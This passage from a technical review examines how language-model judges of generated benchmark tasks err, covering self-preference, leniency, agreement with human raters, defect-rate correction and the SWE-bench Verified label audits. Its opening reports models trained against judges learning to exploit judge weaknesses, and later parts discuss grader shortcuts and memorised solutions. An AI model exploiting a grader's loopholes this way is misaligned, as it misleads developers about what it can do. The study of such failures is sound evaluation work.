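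Training a model against a judge adds another kind of selection, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Froger and colleagues saw an agent learn to exploit a weakness in their grader this way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against seven judges, and it exploited a weakness in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first weakness it exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model initially produced that kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right weakness in only 6 runs. These judges rated answers rather than tasks, but a generator trained against a judge of tasks would probably learn the defects that it often produces and the judge often accepts. A developer who keeps editing the generator's prompt to raise the acceptance rate risks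 selecting for the same defects, though more slowly.

### How well the remedies work

Using a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution, but its benefit may be modest. In the example above, if the new judge passed 25% of defective drafts instead of 30%, the defective share of drafts that pass one verdict would fall from 7.3% to 6.2%. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that panels and order swaps reduce differences between judges but leave any bias that all of them share.

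A majority vote can also preserve the judges' leniency. A majority of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught 19% of the invalid comments. A rule that rejected a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

A developer can reduce self-preference by having a model rewrite all candidates in one style. This helped with answers in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), but it is riskier with tasks because a rewrite may add or remove a requirement. Longer reasoning by the judge reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on a test of following instructions.

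Showing candidates in both orders prevents a consistent position bias from deciding the winner. But if a judge reverses its choice when the order changes, the developer can only record a tie. This would happen in more than half of the comparisons with the judges Awuni and colleagues used. Rating each task separately avoids the problem.

Yes/no questions remove the need for a common scale. Self-preference was much weaker with them than in direct comparisons, but about as strong as with ordinary scores, so the format alone is not enough. Requiring evidence makes the answers easier to check. In the sales task, a judge could be required to quote the sentence that says whether to rank by units or revenue, which would reveal if no such sentence exists. A program can check the quotation, as with Bellibatlu and colleagues' specifications, but not whether it answers the question.

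As described earlier, judges reject more correct programs when they must also explain the verdict and propose a fix. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* warns that they may defend these mistakes persuasively. But in Farrag's replication, model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the actual fault, and 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. The extra output was therefore more useful for repairing programs than for improving the verdicts.

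Hidden human checks are the most direct way to find biases that all the judges share. A reviewer can examine a random sample of accepted tasks and withhold the results from both the generator and the judge, so that neither can adapt to them. If 34 of 200 sampled tasks are defective, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set is about 12% to 23%, which would rule out the 7.3% expected without retries. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows the value of such a check for programs. Of the 69 different programs by one model that passed public tests, 25 failed final tests that the system had not used for selection. For another model, 11 of 62 failed. The system retried only after a rejection, so it could not correct these false acceptances.

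A developer can also plant tasks with known verdicts among the drafts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with answers. Some of its edits make an answer wrong and should change the verdict, while others alter only the wording or format and should not. A developer could do the same with tasks by deleting a necessary detail from one copy and paraphrasing another.

Known verdicts can also be used to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. If the judge accepts a share A of all drafts, a share s of the sound ones and a share d of the defective ones, then the share of sound drafts is (A − d) ÷ (s − d). In the example, that is (0.82 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80, which is correct. Jain and colleagues fitted a model based on this relationship, which reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments from 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge to 1.2. The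 correction is unreliable when the judge is very lenient. With s = 0.96 and d = 0.75, an error of 2 percentage points in A changes the estimate by almost 10 points. The correction also doesn't identify which tasks are defective, and s and d may be different for drafts that a generator has reworded to satisfy the judge.

A limit on retries is easy to set, but allowing even one rewording raises the defective share from 7.3% to 11.3% in the example. Discarding rejected drafts is better when new ones are easy to generate. Otherwise, the developer can record how many verdicts each task needed and send those that passed only after a rejection to a human reviewer. If each task can receive up to five verdicts, the reviewer would see 146 of the 966 accepted tasks, including 106 of the 166 defective ones.

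## What agreement with human raters does and does not establish

Developers usually test a language-model judge of tasks by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This is a good test only if the raters were right and the measure of agreement rewards finding faults.

A judge is reliable if it repeats its verdict when nothing important has changed, and valid if its verdict depends on the fault it is supposed to detect. A judge that approves every task is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

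A judge that misses every unclear text can still agree with people most of the time. In SWE-TQ, 282 of the 300 Python texts (94%) are labeled clear, so a judge that always answered "clear" would agree with 94% of the labels. Its agreement by chance is also 94%, so its kappa is (0.94 − 0.94) ÷ (1 − 0.94) = 0. GPT-5.6 Luna, which identified about 10 of the 18 unclear texts with the plain prompt, had lower raw agreement (92%) but a kappa of 0.41. A developer who chose between the two by raw agreement would pick the judge that always answers "clear".

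### Stable verdicts that miss the fault

Some judges give inconsistent scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score the same answers ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. Averaging repeated scores reduces this noise but does not correct for what the judge consistently misses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both properties on scientific claims. The judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more certain, for instance by removing "may", so the verdict should have changed. Three people checked what each edit did to the meaning. The study reports two figures:

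- S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same.
- R is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changed.

A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. The seven judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so they were stable but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. They reacted to 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier (such as "some" to "all") but only 21% of those that removed a hedge. Some of the misses may be less serious than they look, because Chen and colleagues asked for a score and applied their own cut-off. A judge whose score changed only slightly in response to an edit would count as having missed it.

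Planting paraphrased and damaged copies of tasks among the drafts, as suggested earlier, would give the same two figures for a judge of tasks.

Some reliability statistics can depend more on how much the graded answers differ in quality than on how accurate the judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have got almost the same value, so 0.52 is not evidence that the judge was mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

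The error rates were more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which ones to rewrite.

Judges can also agree because they were all given the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count false assertions by AI agents working in teams. Its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also counted agents that were reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them the same way. The judge in the earlier Django example also answered the wrong question when it credited the tests for matching the reference solution.

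*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using models as judges, treats scores as valid only if they can be interpreted as measurements of a defined concept. A developer who asks for a "quality" score without defining quality has nothing to validate the score against.

### How agreement varies

A judge that agrees with people about one property may disagree with them about another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compares ratings by 11 models with human ratings from 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. It measures agreement with kappa for categories and with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, for graded scores. Where several people rated each item, it also estimates how well a single person agreed with the group. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results.

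| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-generation | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies (types of reasoning) | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Topical Chat (replies in conversation) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| DICES-990 (safety of chatbot replies) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

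GPT-4o matched or beat a single human rater on some datasets and did worse than chance on another. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher, but this variation is a reason to test a judge on the property it will rate. Two open Mixtral models had the highest correlations with human ratings of coherence, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 led on verbosity. The coherence result may not apply to generated tasks, because the coherence of a summary has little to do with whether a test matches its instructions.

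The models also agreed less with experts than with non-experts, and less with ratings of machine-written text than with ratings of human-written text. Both gaps are discouraging for judges of generated tasks, because these tasks are machine-written and many need an expert to check them. Differences between the datasets may explain part of each gap.

The closest comparison to judging task texts may be a study of software requirements that Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) describe in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*. In that study, Llama-2, an early open model, agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

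High agreement can also come from features unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in five public datasets from surface features such as length. When choosing between two answers, their predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons by Zheng and colleagues. A judge that preferred the same features would look partly valid on these datasets. Bavaresco and colleagues add that models and people may agree because they share a bias. If neither detects a missing detail in a task, their agreement makes the judge look better than it is.

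### Judging how difficult a task is

Developers often want a judge to rate difficulty as well, since a benchmark needs tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems from the website LeetCode as easy, medium or hard. It matched the website's label for 37.75% of them, compared with about 33% for random guessing. It called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy and only 21 hard.

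A conventional statistical model reached 86%, but the comparison was unfair because that model also received numerical data. The data included the share of submissions that LeetCode had accepted, which is almost a direct measure of difficulty. Tabib and Deedar had removed such data from GPT-4o's prompt, along with explicit limits on input size. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o judged difficulty badly from the remaining text, but it does not show that GPT-4o would ignore the numbers if it had them.

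GPT-4o wrote 385 problems that were supposed to be hard, then labelled 384 of them medium. The labels were consistent, but they would be useless for sorting the problems by difficulty. Nobody established how hard the problems were, so "medium" may have been right. Running several models on them and recording how many succeed would give better evidence.

### When more than one rating is defensible

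Many task texts have no single correct rating, although the usual way to validate a judge assumes that every item has one. On the SWE-bench scale, for example, a careful reader could give the original sales task either a 1 (it has gaps, but there is a sensible interpretation) or a 2 (it is unclear what a correct solution would be).

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens when raters must choose one answer even though they find more than one reasonable. Suppose a person and a language-model judge both consider "clear" and "unclear" reasonable for each of 100 borderline tasks. When forced to choose, the person picks "clear" 80% of the time and the judge picks "unclear" 80% of the time. If they choose independently, they will agree on average on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the tasks, even though they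 consider the same answers reasonable for every task.

Guerdan and colleagues have raters mark every answer they find reasonable, instead of only one, and call the marked answers a response set. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a judge by the usual single-answer method sometimes led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

Simulations in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest two cheaper improvements. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than any other change tested. With a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable, one rating per item did as well as three without it. In a study of task texts, "maybe" ratings would also identify the texts that need another sentence.

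Reasonable disagreement between raters can still come from a defect in the task. If competent readers reasonably disagree about whether "best-selling" means units or revenue, the text is ambiguous, and it remains ambiguous even if most of them choose revenue.

### What happened to the labels of SWE-bench Verified

Several of the studies above tested judges against the human labels behind SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI collected with unusual care. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the three annotators for each task came from a group of 93 experienced Python developers. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks labelled by OpenAI's engineers. The developers were not necessarily experts in the software they assessed, but they had time to get to know it.

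At least one annotator considered the tests unfair in 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks, and 38% of the tasks had underspecified texts. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks because of these or other problems and chose 500 of the rest. It acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but accepted this to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

In June 2025 the procedure still looked adequate. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems solved, and found 14 invalid.

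A larger audit found more. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
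| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features missing from the text | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one of these tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task's text. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and broken tasks are more common among those. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of 500, or 16.4%, would be flawed. This is a minimum, because a test can accept the solution that o3 usually writes and still reject other correct ones, and tests that are too weak would rarely cause the failures that put a task into the audit.

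All three annotators had passed these 82 tasks, but that doesn't mean they were careless. If 1,200 of the 1,699 tasks were defective and each annotator independently missed 40% of the defective ones, all three would miss 6.4% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or about 77 tasks. The engineers in 2026 also had an advantage because they knew that a strong model had struggled with each task.

Errors like these distort any test that treats the labels as correct when scoring a judge. A perfect judge would flag at least 82 of the 500 tasks. Its false positive rate against the 2024 labels would be at least 16.4%, even though every flag was right. It would also seem to miss defects in the tasks that OpenAI removed, wherever a single annotator had objected without good reason. It could therefore score worse than a judge that had learned the annotators' habits.

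It is fairer to have people examine the disagreements before counting them as the judge's errors, looking for evidence that settles the matter, such as a correct solution that the tests reject. This matters because BenchGuard flagged missing information that expert reviewers had overlooked, and the cleaning of SWE-TQ removed labels on which all the annotators had agreed. The random checks of approved tasks recommended earlier are still needed to find faults that both the judge and the annotators missed.

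OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After the July 2026 audit described earlier, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Estimating the true share of defects

An imperfect judge's verdicts can still give an estimate of the true share of defects, as the previous section explained for accepted drafts. Researchers usually write this correction in terms of sensitivity, another name for recall, and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The judge's flags consist of real defects and false alarms:

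flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

If a judge flags 25% of tasks as defective, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the true defect rate is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 30%. In a set of 1,000 tasks, 300 would then be defective, and the judge would flag 180 of those and 70 of the 700 sound ones, for a total of 250, or 25%.

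The correction can be small when false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security faults in add-ons for AI agents, flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Correcting for a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% raised the rate to 26.5%.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **The error rates carry over.** The judge must make errors at the same rates on the new tasks as on the labelled ones. If a developer measured a sensitivity of 80% on planted defects, but the judge catches only 60% of natural ones, the example above would give 21% instead of 30%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, names constant error rates as a limitation.
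- **The labels are right.** Sensitivity and specificity are themselves comparisons with human labels, so errors like those in SWE-bench Verified affect the result.
- **The judge is better than chance.** *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that sensitivity and specificity must not add up to exactly 1, because the formula would then divide by zero. It also requires the labelled tasks and the new tasks to be independent samples.

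*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate of the defect rate becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is small. For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 20% flags one task in ten, the estimated share of defective tasks is a half at a specificity of 100%, a third at 95%, and zero at 90%. Few developers have enough labelled tasks to tell these cases apart.

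The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags fewer tasks than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. But a low flagged rate is weak evidence that defects are rare, because a judge that cannot recognise a fault will not report it, however common it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a dataset in which the judge flagged nothing, and concludes that such a result cannot put a limit on the true defect rate without independent human data.

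Error rates measured on a small sample add uncertainty. In the 30% example, suppose the developer measured sensitivity on 100 defective tasks and specificity on 100 sound ones, and the judge then rated 1,000 new tasks. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 41%. Having the judge rate more new tasks would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled tasks.

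### Sound tasks that measure the wrong ability

A task can be clear, coherent and correctly graded and still not measure what its author intended. This is a failure of construct validity, and the task's files may contain no sign of it.

Memory is one cause. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django 4.1 had introduced this parameter. Separately, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and all three reproduced details of some task descriptions or solutions. A model can also recall the solution to a perfectly specified task, so success may reflect memory instead of programming skill. A judge cannot tell which by reading the task, because the answer depends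 on what the tested model saw in training.

A score can also reflect the software around the model. Brand and Denain report that GPT-4o solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified with one set of tools and 33.2% with another. They also point out that the benchmark covers little of software engineering. All its tasks come from 12 Python projects, nearly half from Django, and annotators expected about 90% to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The whole set is therefore not a fair test of software engineering, though each task may fairly test the ability to fix a small bug.

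Passing the tests may also differ from doing the work well. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR adjusted for this noise by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%.

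After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which suggests the tests were weak. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. So even tests that correctly measure whether a bug is fixed can mislead about whether a maintainer could use the change. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to criticism, so the figure does not measure what current agents could achieve with feedback.

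Evidence about the intended ability has to come from outside the task's files:

| Another explanation for a high score | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model remembers the solution | Scores on similar tasks that are new or private |
| A shortcut works | The grader's verdict on a submission that uses the shortcut |
| The surrounding tools do much of the work | Scores of the same model with different tools |
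| The tasks cover only part of the ability | A comparison by experts of the whole set with a written definition |
| Success does not carry over to real work | A comparison of scores with results outside the benchmark |

For the sales task, a developer could check whether the grader rejects the shortcut mentioned earlier, copying the first three product names. Even if it does, the developer needs to know whether models that do well on such tasks also summarise real company data well.

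A judge can point out topics that a task set omits and suggest shortcuts to try. But selecting tasks for clarity can also make a benchmark less representative. Brand and Denain note that SWE-bench Verified contains mostly well-written reports with clearly defined solutions, whereas engineers often have to work out what a vague request means. If a developer wants to measure that skill too, the benchmark can't do so once a judge has removed every vague task. It would need deliberately vague tasks and a grader that accepts every reasonable interpretation or gives credit for asking a question.
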